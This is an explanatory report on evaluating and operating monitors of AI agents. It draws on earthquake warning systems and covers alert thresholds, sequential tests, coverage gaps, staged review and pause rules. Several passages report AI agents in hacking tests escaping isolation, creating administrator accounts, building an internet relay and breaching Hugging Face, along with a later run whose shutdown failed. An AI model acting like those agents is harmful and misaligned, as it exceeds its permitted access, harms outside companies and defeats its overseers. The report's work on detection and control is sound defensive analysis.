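A company can compare its alerts with a second list of incidents, drawn from reports by employees, customers and other companies. Suppose employees report 20 real incidents without having seen the monitor's results, and the monitor flagged 16 of them. Its estimated recall is 80%. If the monitor flagged 200 real incidents in total, about 250 probably took place and it missed about 50. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches.

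The calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to flag incidents that employees report and incidents that they don't. Usually it is more likely to flag the reported ones, because an obvious incident, such as an agent deleting a shared folder, is easier for both employees and the monitor to detect. The estimate of recall will then be too high.

Having few incidents also makes it hard to estimate how often a monitor misses them. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with behavior they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but catching every case on a short list is weak evidence that a monitor rarely misses any. If employees had reported ten incidents, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

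Users can reveal problems without filing a report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior from users' responses. This could uncover failures that no one thought to test for, such as a model that ignores an instruction until the user complains. It is much less useful for detecting misuse, because a fraudster who gets a convincing fake invoice has no reason to complain.

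### Results from OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. It can assess images that no one has identified before, whereas the older method of matching digital fingerprints finds only known ones. From a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

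Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images and 100 of them are abusive. The new classifier would flag 520, still including about 100 abusive ones, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. OpenAI also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which describes the same improvement.

This spares reviewers much distressing work, but it leaves recall uncertain. If the existing tool misses half of all abusive images, a new tool that finds the same number also misses about half.

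Three companies that tested the classifier early reported very different figures:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision for the strongest flags |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children | Recall for one kind of material |

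The figures from fal and invideo AI are not comparable enough to show that the classifier was three times as accurate at fal. The figure from fal leaves out weaker flags, which are more likely to be wrong. A ban depends on a company's rules as well as on the image, and a reviewer might confirm a flag without banning anyone. The companies' users also differ, so the base rates probably do too. Each company that adopts the classifier will have to measure precision on its own traffic, at the threshold it plans to use.

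A single recall figure can also hide large differences between groups. OpenAI published results by estimated age, race and sex, using data from past cases obtained through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier was therefore about two and a half to four times as likely to miss an abusive image tagged as showing Black people.

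If Black-tagged images made up a tenth of a test set and recall for everyone else was 88%, overall recall would be about 85%, and few readers would suspect a problem. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but produce more false alarms in every group. Better training data might help without adding false alarms, but OpenAI would first have to find out what causes the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such figures.

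### When the monitor isn't running

The methods above measure how well a monitor classifies the activity it receives, so they can give excellent results while a serious incident happens somewhere the monitor doesn't cover.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had monitors reading its models' reasoning across a large majority of its internal coding-agent activity. The monitors did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so they could not have raised an alert at any threshold.

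Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI received its own security alert from a separate system that had detected unusual use of credentials. OpenAI connected the alert to the disclosed intrusion on July 20. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of those signs. A company that counts only its monitor's alerts would leave out warnings like these.

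OpenAI later tested its monitors on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that coverage was the main problem, but weaker evidence of how the monitor would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behavior. Google had likewise learned from the 2023 Turkey earthquake before it reran its system on that event. A company can get a fairer result by setting aside some incidents for testing and never using them to improve the monitor.

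Coverage needs a measurement of its own. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separate claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model and that they would detect a rogue agent if there was one. If incidents are equally likely everywhere, the two combine simply:

overall recall = coverage × recall on monitored activity

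METR estimated that monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic as of July 21, according to Bot Mutiny. If monitoring caught 90% of incidents in the traffic it covered, it would catch about 68% to 85% of incidents overall. OpenAI reported 99.9% coverage in March, but only for internal coding traffic, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. They do show how much a coverage figure depends on which activity a company includes in the total.

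The formula is probably too optimistic for AI agents. The July tests ran with reduced safeguards, on models that were trying to hack something, so incidents were more likely than in ordinary office work. A company that monitors 94% of its traffic could miss most of its serious incidents if they happen in the other 6%.

To measure coverage, a company can compare the monitor's log with a record that the monitor doesn't produce, such as computing bills or network logs. If the bills show 1,000 agent sessions and the monitor scored 900, the company should find out what happened in the other 100. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

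### When to measure again

A new model can change the kinds of failure a monitor has to detect, as OpenAI's long-running model did. A company should therefore test its monitor before giving people access to a new model, and again after they have used it for a few weeks. The second test should include planted cases based on whatever went wrong during those weeks.

New users change the base rate and the mix of harmless traffic. If real misuse becomes half as common, the precision of the monitor in the first section's example falls from 7.4% to 3.8%. The quickest way to check for such changes is for reviewers to read a fresh sample of alerts and of conversations just below the threshold.

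A policy change can alter which cases count as real incidents. If a company bans something it used to allow, reviewers have to relabel old cases before they can compare this month's recall with last month's. A policy change may also affect what users do. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI has started to show a warning in ChatGPT and pause access for 24 hours when someone tries to find child sexual abuse material. If flags then decline, some people may have stopped and others may have learned to disguise their requests. Planted requests with similar disguises would help tell these explanations apart.

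When a company replaces the monitor itself, it can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while and have reviewers read the cases where the two versions disagree. The reviewers will see which correct alerts the company would gain or lose by switching, but not the cases that both versions miss.

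## Deciding how long to wait before alerting

A large earthquake looks like a small one until it has had time to grow. If a warning system holds its alerts until strong shaking is certain, the people nearest the fault get little or no warning. There is a similar choice between alerting early and waiting for more evidence when an AI agent has done something odd but not yet clearly wrong.

In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the longest warnings that are physically possible. They imagined a system that adds no delay and always has the rupture's current location and size. It can also predict slightly ahead, because earthquakes tend to build up and die down in about equal time. If a rupture has lasted 3 seconds and is still gaining strength, it will probably last at least 6 seconds and reach about magnitude 6.5.

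The first section's example of a magnitude 8 earthquake that runs down the San Andreas fault to San Francisco comes from their study. These are the results for all four alert thresholds, given as a share of the acceleration of gravity:

| Alert when expected shaking in San Francisco reaches | Time since the rupture began | Magnitude so far | Warning before shaking of that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
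| 2% | About 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% | About 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | About 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% | About 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Damaging shaking, at 20%, arrives about 75 seconds after the start. A resident who accepts an alert at 2% has about 55 seconds to prepare, while one who waits for the 20% alert has about 8. But waiting gives the resident a better idea of whether the earthquake will keep growing. At 20 seconds, it is more likely to stop than to grow to magnitude 8, and if it stops early, people in San Francisco may feel almost nothing.

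### Where every alert comes too late

Some places can't get a useful warning of strong shaking even from a perfect system. Suppose someone 65 kilometers from the source wants an alert only when shaking will exceed 10%. Shaking that strong at that distance takes an earthquake of about magnitude 8, which the ideal system needs about 18 seconds to recognize. The damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometers per second and arrive in just under 19 seconds, almost at the same time as the alert. With a 20% threshold, the alert comes too late at most distances.

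Real systems add delays. Minson and colleagues give the example of a system that takes 2 seconds to detect an earthquake and deliver the alert, and a user who takes 3 seconds to act. In those 5 seconds the damaging waves travel about 17 kilometers, so nobody closer than that can act in time, whatever the threshold. When Marcou and colleagues replayed the 2023 Turkey earthquake, alerts very close to the epicenter arrived at almost the same time with thresholds of MMI 3, 4 and 5. People there need a faster system, or protection that doesn't depend on an alert, such as a stronger building.

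### Adding up evidence one step at a time

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for making a decision as evidence arrives piece by piece. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely it is to appear in a real event as in a harmless case. The test keeps a running total of the natural logarithms of these ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

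For example, suppose an agent opens a file of passwords, which happens five times as often in unauthorized sessions as in ordinary ones. The total rises by 1.6, the natural logarithm of 5. If the agent then makes a routine edit that is half as common in unauthorized sessions, the total falls by 0.7. The monitor alerts when the total rises above an upper threshold, dismisses the case when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise continues monitoring.

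Wald showed where to draw the lines for given error rates:

upper line = (1 − miss rate) / (false alarm rate)

lower line = (miss rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate here is the false positive rate from earlier sections. The formulas give likelihood ratios, but the running total uses their logarithms.

Suppose a company accepts a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The upper line is 0.9/0.01, or 90, which has a natural logarithm of 4.5. The lower line is about 0.1, which has a natural logarithm of −2.3. Of all real events, 90% end at the upper line and 10% at the lower one, so the total when the decision is made averages 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 2.3, or 3.8. If each step of a real event adds an average of 0.5 to the total, a decision takes about 8 steps.

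Now suppose the company wants a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The upper line rises to 9,000, with a logarithm of 9.1, and the average total at the decision rises to 8.0. A decision takes about 16 steps. (Both waits are slightly too short, because the last piece of evidence usually carries the total a little past the line.)

The company has cut its false alarms by a factor of 100 while only doubling the wait before an alert. Each further tenfold cut adds about four steps to the wait. That trade-off is good if each step is just another line of an agent's reasoning, but terrible if the agent deletes a database at each step.

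No test with the same error rates has a shorter average wait than Wald's sequential test, which saves time by stopping early in obvious cases. If the evidence at each step follows a bell curve, a test with a fixed number of steps needs about 13 steps where Wald's needs 8 on average, and about 25 where Wald's needs 16.

Rare events need a higher threshold, so they take longer to confirm. In the earlier example with ten real cases among ten million conversations, an alert was worthwhile only if the evidence was about 10,000 times as likely in a real case as in any other conversation. That is close to the threshold of 9,000 here.

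The calculation assumes that each step provides independent evidence. If an agent retries the same blocked command 16 times because of a typing error, the retries amount to one piece of evidence, and counting them separately will push the total over the threshold much too soon. To avoid this, a company can count a repeated action only once or give the repeats less weight.

### When waiting costs more than a false alarm

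The cost rule for setting thresholds compared an alert now with no alert at all. Often the company can also wait for a check that will settle the matter. Suppose *p* is the probability that the event is real, *F* is the cost of a false alarm, and *D* is the extra harm a real event would do during the wait. If the company would otherwise alert now, waiting is better when

*pD* < (1 − *p*)*F*

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is stealing data, and a mistaken pause costs $1,000. Waiting for a check saves an expected $900 in mistaken pauses, so it is worthwhile if a real theft would do less than $9,000 of extra harm in the meantime. If the theft does $500 of harm a minute, the company can wait up to 18 minutes for the check, but at $5,000 a minute it should wait less than two minutes.

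A check that can itself be wrong is worth less than this, so the real limits are shorter.

### Events that begin partway through

Wald's test assumes that a case is either real or harmless from the first step. But an agent can work normally for hours before it does anything wrong. If 100 harmless steps each lower the total by 0.5 and the test has no lower line, the total is −50 when the trouble starts. If each step then raises the total by 0.5, it takes 109 steps to reach the alert threshold of 4.5. With a lower line, the monitor would have judged the agent harmless and stopped watching long before the trouble started.

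CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", solves this problem with one change, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The total can never fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + new evidence)

In this invented example, the trouble starts at step 4 and the alert line is 4.5:

| Step | New evidence | Ordinary total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
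| 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | +1.5 | 2 | 5 (alert) |

With CUSUM, good behavior in the past no longer offsets bad behavior now. But CUSUM has no rule for closing a case as harmless, so if it runs long enough, chance alone will eventually push the total over the threshold. A company therefore has to choose how many harmless steps should pass, on average, between false alarms.

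If the line is at *h*, the average number of steps between false alarms is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup>. A line at 4.5 guarantees an average of only 90 steps, and one at 9.1 guarantees 9,000. The line has to be at 13.8 to guarantee an average of at least a million steps, and a real event that adds 0.5 per step takes about 28 steps to reach it. A company whose agents take a million steps a day would then average at most about one false alarm a day.

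### The stages of OpenAI's monitor

Both methods involve waiting for the agent to take more actions. A monitor can also analyze the agent's past actions more closely, which takes computing power and time but doesn't require another harmful step.

OpenAI has changed how it makes this trade-off. In March 2026, its monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor could use everything the agent had done, but if an agent caused damage in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review came almost six hours after the damage.

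OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system that starts checking an agent while it is still working. Activation probes, which read signals from inside the model, check every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more and more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. In October, OpenAI described the stages listed in the first section, from these probes to human responders.

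The table shows how such a design can trade time for accuracy. It uses invented numbers for a company that monitors a million stretches of agent activity, ten of which are real incidents. Each stage keeps 95% of the real incidents that reach it.

| Stage | What it adds | Time since the first flag | Real cases left | Harmless cases left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | A quick signal from every token | None | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
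| AI reviewer | A reading of the flagged activity in context | 1 minute | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Investigative agent | Related records and earlier actions | 10 minutes | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| Further investigation | A slower check of the whole sequence | 30 minutes | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

The probes add almost no delay, but they raise far too many false flags for anyone to read them all. The AI reviewer removes 9,500 harmless cases in a minute. The last stage takes another 20 minutes to remove 40 more, and on average it also discards about half a real case. The last stage is worthwhile before waking someone up, but probably not before blocking one risky command. A company can take some actions before the last stage finishes.

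Each later stage checks only the sessions that the previous stage flags, so the probes need a low threshold. If they miss a dangerous session, no later stage will check it unless the agent does something else that triggers the probes.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. Because the 30 minutes begin only when the monitor flags the activity, an alert that meets the target can come 40 minutes after the first harmful step if the probes take ten minutes to react. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

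The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, although this varies considerably among workloads. That is much more than the roughly 1% Anthropic reports for its newer misuse classifiers, perhaps because the investigators have to read long sequences of actions. Starting with probes that need little computing power limits the total. In the table, the AI reviewer reads only about 1% of the activity. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also puts such probes first in its misuse monitor, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

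### Acting before the evidence is complete

The sender issues a provisional alert early, then updates or cancels it later. Japan's earthquake warning system works partly this way. Minson and colleagues describe how the Japan Meteorological Agency typically alerts the areas closest to the epicenter first, then adds more distant areas if the earthquake grows. People about to feel the shaking don't have to wait until the agency knows how far it will spread.

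The weak point of provisional alerts is the correction. In 2016, the agency cancelled its false magnitude 9.1 forecast, but the cancellation did not reach some app operators in time. An AI company that sends provisional alerts should send corrections through the same channel as the alerts. It should also state in each alert when the next update will come, so that recipients know to ask for one if it doesn't arrive.

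Provisional alerts are most useful when the recipient can take easy precautions in the meantime. If a company suspects that its agent has entered someone else's system, the system's owner can save logs and change passwords while the company investigates. If the alert turns out to be false, the owner has wasted an hour or two. A provisional accusation against a user is much harder to take back.

Another option is to take a mild action first and a severe one later. Train operators can slow their trains when an earthquake might become dangerous and speed up again if it doesn't. USGS's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits* quotes Men-Andrin Meier, a study coauthor, who also suggests that people put down saws and hazardous chemicals and back away from warehouse racks.

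For an agent, the mild action could be to cut off its network access, and the severe one to pause it. Suppose the company uses the two upper lines from the worked case, 4.5 for cutting off the network and 9.1 for pausing. At 0.5 per step, a real event reaches the first line after about 9 steps and the second after about 18. The company would wrongly disconnect agents about 100 times as often as it wrongly paused them, which is reasonable only if most agents can go without a network for a while. The mild action also has to fit the harm, since cutting off the network doesn't stop an agent that is deleting files on its own machine.

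Slowing the agent down can also help, depending on where the evidence comes from. Suppose an agent runs 30 commands a minute and an investigation takes ten minutes. At full speed, the agent runs 300 commands before the investigation ends. If the company slows it to one command a minute, it runs ten. But if the monitor needs 16 more commands to reach a decision, the agent will run all 16 at either speed.

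A company can get much of the benefit with less delay by holding back only the commands that could do serious harm. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run. It then blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

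For agents, this seems the best of the three approaches, because the check happens before the harm and the rest of the work continues. But every action of that kind has to wait for the check, even if it is harmless. The reviewer also judges one action at a time, so a company still needs a monitor that looks at the whole sequence.

### Fast harms and slow ones

In the Hugging Face incident, agents in a hacking test obtained administrator rights to Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, at 20:15 UTC on June 26, 2026. They created one administrator account at 20:28 and another at 20:37, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. If the current monitor had flagged the first step immediately and sent an alert 30 minutes later, at 20:45, both accounts would already have existed.

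The alert would still have been useful. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to pause the agents, they would have done so at 21:15, well before the agents downloaded a plug-in for running commands on the server at 23:01. The agents first ran a plug-in of this kind on June 29.

| Harm | Time it took or typically takes | What an alert after 30 minutes can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files | Seconds or minutes | Help with recovery and prevent a repeat |
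| Agents create administrator accounts | 13 and 22 minutes after they gained the rights | Stop them from using the accounts |
| Agents build a relay to the internet on an outside website (May 26) | 45 minutes after their first upload to the site | Prevent it if staff act within 15 minutes |
| An intruder takes over a company's cloud systems | About three hours in one of Anthropic's cases | Prevent most of it |
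| Agents with internet access breach Hugging Face | Three to five days | Prevent it |
| A fraudster works through a series of victims | Weeks or months | Protect later victims |

For harms that are over within minutes, the company needs a check before the action or an automatic block, because even an accurate alert comes too late after 30 minutes. A 30-minute delay hardly matters for a fraud that runs for months, and the company can wait a day for better evidence if few people will lose money in that time.

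When a harm develops slowly, the company is more likely to miss the connection between weak signs that are far apart in time. In late May, an OpenAI team saw early signs of the Hugging Face breach when agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected something scanning the research network for openings. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. The breach began on July 11. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such signs.

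A running total for the whole research environment might have helped. Suppose each of those two signs was ten times as likely when agents were breaking out as during ordinary testing. Each would add 2.3 to the total, so neither alone would reach an alert threshold of 4.5, but together they would bring the total to 4.6 on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Such numbers are easy to choose in hindsight. In June, someone would have had to decide how much a scan during a hacking test should add to the total, when hacking tests often involve scans.

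A person can also spread misuse over many conversations. Suppose a fraudster has 20 conversations a week and each adds 0.1 to the total. A single total for the account passes 9.1 in the fifth week, but a total that restarts from zero with each conversation never gets above 0.1, however long the fraud goes on.

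## Deciding which alerts need a human decision

Human review is often the slowest stage between the first sign of trouble and a response. A company can ask for a person's approval before the system acts (approval first), let the system act and allow a person to reverse it (action first), or leave people out of the decision (fully automatic). These arrangements differ most when nobody answers the alert:

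| Arrangement | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A reviewer decides whether to close a flagged account | The flagged activity continues |
| Action first | A monitor pauses an agent until someone lets it continue | The activity stays stopped |
| Fully automatic | A phone sounds an earthquake alert | Nothing changes, because nobody had to answer |

After pausing a long-running model in 2026, OpenAI restored limited access with a monitor that acts before a person reviews the alert. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who looks at what the model did and can let it continue if the monitor was wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. The user is a well-informed reviewer because they know what they asked the model to do, but they also want the task finished, which may make them too quick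 to let the model continue.

### Why earthquake alerts go out without approval

Earthquake alerts are fully automatic because human approval would use up most of the warning time. If a seismologist took ten seconds to approve each alert, the damaging waves would travel 25 miles in the meantime, and the area that gets no warning would extend that much farther in every direction. The town in the first section, 60 miles from the earthquake, would get 8 seconds of warning instead of 18.

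The seismologist would also have little to add, since they would see the same sensor readings as the software. They might notice an absurd reading, such as the 10 meters of ground motion at Futtsu in 2016, but engineers can program the software to reject those.

People still choose the thresholds in advance, when they have months to debate them. After an alert goes out, they cancel it if it is false, explain what happened and repair the system. Cancelling can be slow, as it was after the false Nevada alert. An AI company that automates a response needs people ready to do the same jobs.

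### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, a person, not a faulty automated monitor, sent phones across Hawaii a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The alert told people to seek shelter and said it was not a drill.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated and published its *Report and Recommendations* that April. A supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message made to sound as if it came from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording included the word "exercise" several times, but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real, selected the live alert and clicked to confirm. Other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise.

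The software asked the officer to confirm, but it used the same question for tests and real alerts. The officer believed a missile was coming, so asking again could not reveal the mistake. Requiring a colleague's approval probably would have revealed it, because the officer's colleagues had understood the message correctly.

The correction took 38 minutes, although the agency knew almost immediately that the alert was false:

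| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:10 | Pacific Command has confirmed that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops it from reaching more phones but tells nobody that it was false |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones |

The agency had no prepared message for correcting a false alert and no procedure for sending one, so staff had to work out which kind of message they could use, check with the federal emergency agency and write the text. The FCC recommended that agencies require at least two authorized people to approve high-impact alerts, keep tests separate from the live system, and prepare procedures for correcting false alerts.

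A second approval made sense in Hawaii because officials had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and a missile's impact, and half a minute of checking would use little of that time. An AI company could also require two people to approve a public warning about a dangerous agent, and draft a correction in advance in case the warning is wrong.

### OpenAI's default-pause rule

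In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a rule that makes pausing an activity the default when staff are unsure whether an alert is false. If its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to determine "conclusively" that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

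News outlets made the rule sound stricter than it is in OpenAI's own wording. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, staff are "required" to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the new procedures call for an immediate pause of the training run or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in time. In OpenAI's wording, a person still has to pause the run, so an agent could keep running if nobody answered the page. To prevent this, a company could have the system pause the agent automatically if nobody clears the alert within a set time.

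The rule matters most for alerts that staff can't confirm or rule out. Suppose a company gets 100 top-priority alerts, ten of which are real. Within 30 minutes, staff confirm four real alerts and rule out 60 false ones. Six of the remaining 36 are real.

| Rule | Real incidents paused | Mistaken pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if staff show that the alert is real | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Pause unless staff show that the alert is false | 10 of 10 | 30 |

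The default-pause rule stops six more incidents but also causes 30 mistaken pauses, or five for each additional incident stopped. That is worthwhile if stopping an incident at that point avoids more than five times the harm that a mistaken pause causes. The cost rule gives the same result, since each unsettled alert has a one in six chance of being real.

The default-pause rule also requires researchers to find evidence that an alert is false before their training run can resume. Researchers who want the run to continue have a reason to find innocent explanations, and they often know best where to look. If the safety team instead had to prove that something was wrong, the researchers could keep the run going by leaving the question open.

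Some alerts are much easier to disprove than others. If the monitor flags an agent for using a password, staff may quickly find a record showing that the agent had permission. They would find it far harder to show in half an hour that an agent did not copy any data to a hidden location. A rule that pauses a run unless staff disprove the alert within that time will therefore cause more mistaken pauses for some types of alert than for others. The deadline may also tempt tired staff to clear an alert on weak evidence, so someone who doesn't work on the run should check a sample of the cleared alerts.

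The monitoring behind the rule also adds overhead of roughly 20%. A spokesperson said this falls on internal research and that customers won't pay for it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total overhead. The total may also be growing. When OpenAI decided on August 7 that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring beyond training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools.

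The agent can continue to do harm while staff investigate, so the company could instead pause it as soon as the alert arrives and investigate afterward. In the example, suppose staff take an average of 15 minutes to settle each of the 64 alerts they can settle. Pausing immediately would add 30 hours of mistaken pauses across the 90 false alerts and stop the ten real incidents a combined four hours sooner. Immediate pausing is better if an hour of a real incident does more than 7.5 times as much harm as an hour of mistaken pausing. That seems likely for an agent that may be breaking into another company's systems. Even a five-minute pause might be expensive for a large training run that is slow to restart, so the company could cut off the run's network access first.

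### Making sure that the stop works

On September 20, 2026, a month after OpenAI announced the rule, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access contacted a public chatbot during a test, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

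Detection and the page to staff both worked in this case. If the 30-minute deadline applied to this alert, the run continued for roughly two hours past it. A company that measured only how quickly staff acknowledge alerts would have recorded an excellent result of three minutes. It should also measure the time until the activity stops, and a person should confirm the stop from a source other than the stop command, such as the record of the model's current output. If the activity hasn't stopped within a few minutes, that person needs another way to stop it.

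In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitor detects a possible problem. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
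2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

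At the previous example's speed of 30 commands a minute, an agent could run about 17 more commands in 35 seconds and 900 during a 30-minute human review. For alerts that go to staff first, a faster decision would therefore save much more time than a faster stop. Because the stop acts on the model's output, a program the agent has already started could presumably keep running unless another safeguard stops it.

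Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. This removes one way for a stop to fail without anyone noticing. It also means that one fault could interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research, which the system now covers. OpenAI apparently accepts that risk, as it is extending Control Room to other research. But failing closed doesn't help if a monitor never sends the stop order, because Control Room would still be working normally and the job would keep its permission. Regular drills with a harmless job could test the whole process, from the alert to the job's last line of output.

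### Stops and alerts for outside developers

OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. The service checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when the stakes are high, for instance when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. In some cases it stops the conversation, and in others it only sends an alert. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* lists what decides this:

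| How the developer's software connects | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| Through OpenAI's Responses interface, in a way that lets OpenAI recognize later parts of a conversation | OpenAI can block the rest of the conversation |
| Through the same interface, without such a link between requests | OpenAI can send an alert, but does not stop the conversation automatically |
| Through the Chat Completions interface | This monitor does not run, though other safety checks do |

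Whether an action leads to a stop or an alert therefore depends on technical factors, not on how dangerous the action is. An agent that deletes a company's records might be stopped in one program and continue in another that uses the same model. Alerts also go only to developers who have set up a way to receive them, and doing so does not turn on automatic stops. A developer whose agents can do serious damage should check which row of the table applies before relying on the service.

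These automatic stops leave little room for a human decision, because developers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation. They can start the work again, but they could lose a long session to a false alarm. The person who reviews the stop also has limited evidence. The alert gives only a category as its reason, and sometimes gives no reason, for instance for customers whose data OpenAI does not keep. OpenAI advises developers to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work, since a flag does not prove that the agent or the user did anything wrong.

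The review has to cover what happened before the stop as well. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action before it happens, so a harmful command may already have run, and stopping the conversation won't undo it. A notice that OpenAI has paused a request shows only that OpenAI registered the block, and the agent may not have stopped. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

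### Whether people correct automated advice

A human reviewer can catch a monitor's mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it and are right when they do. Experiments in other fields suggest that many people are bad at this.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

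One reason is that people follow advice that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
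|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice better than the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

People can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists partly discounted the AI's predictions and failed to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Their diagnoses did improve when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked.

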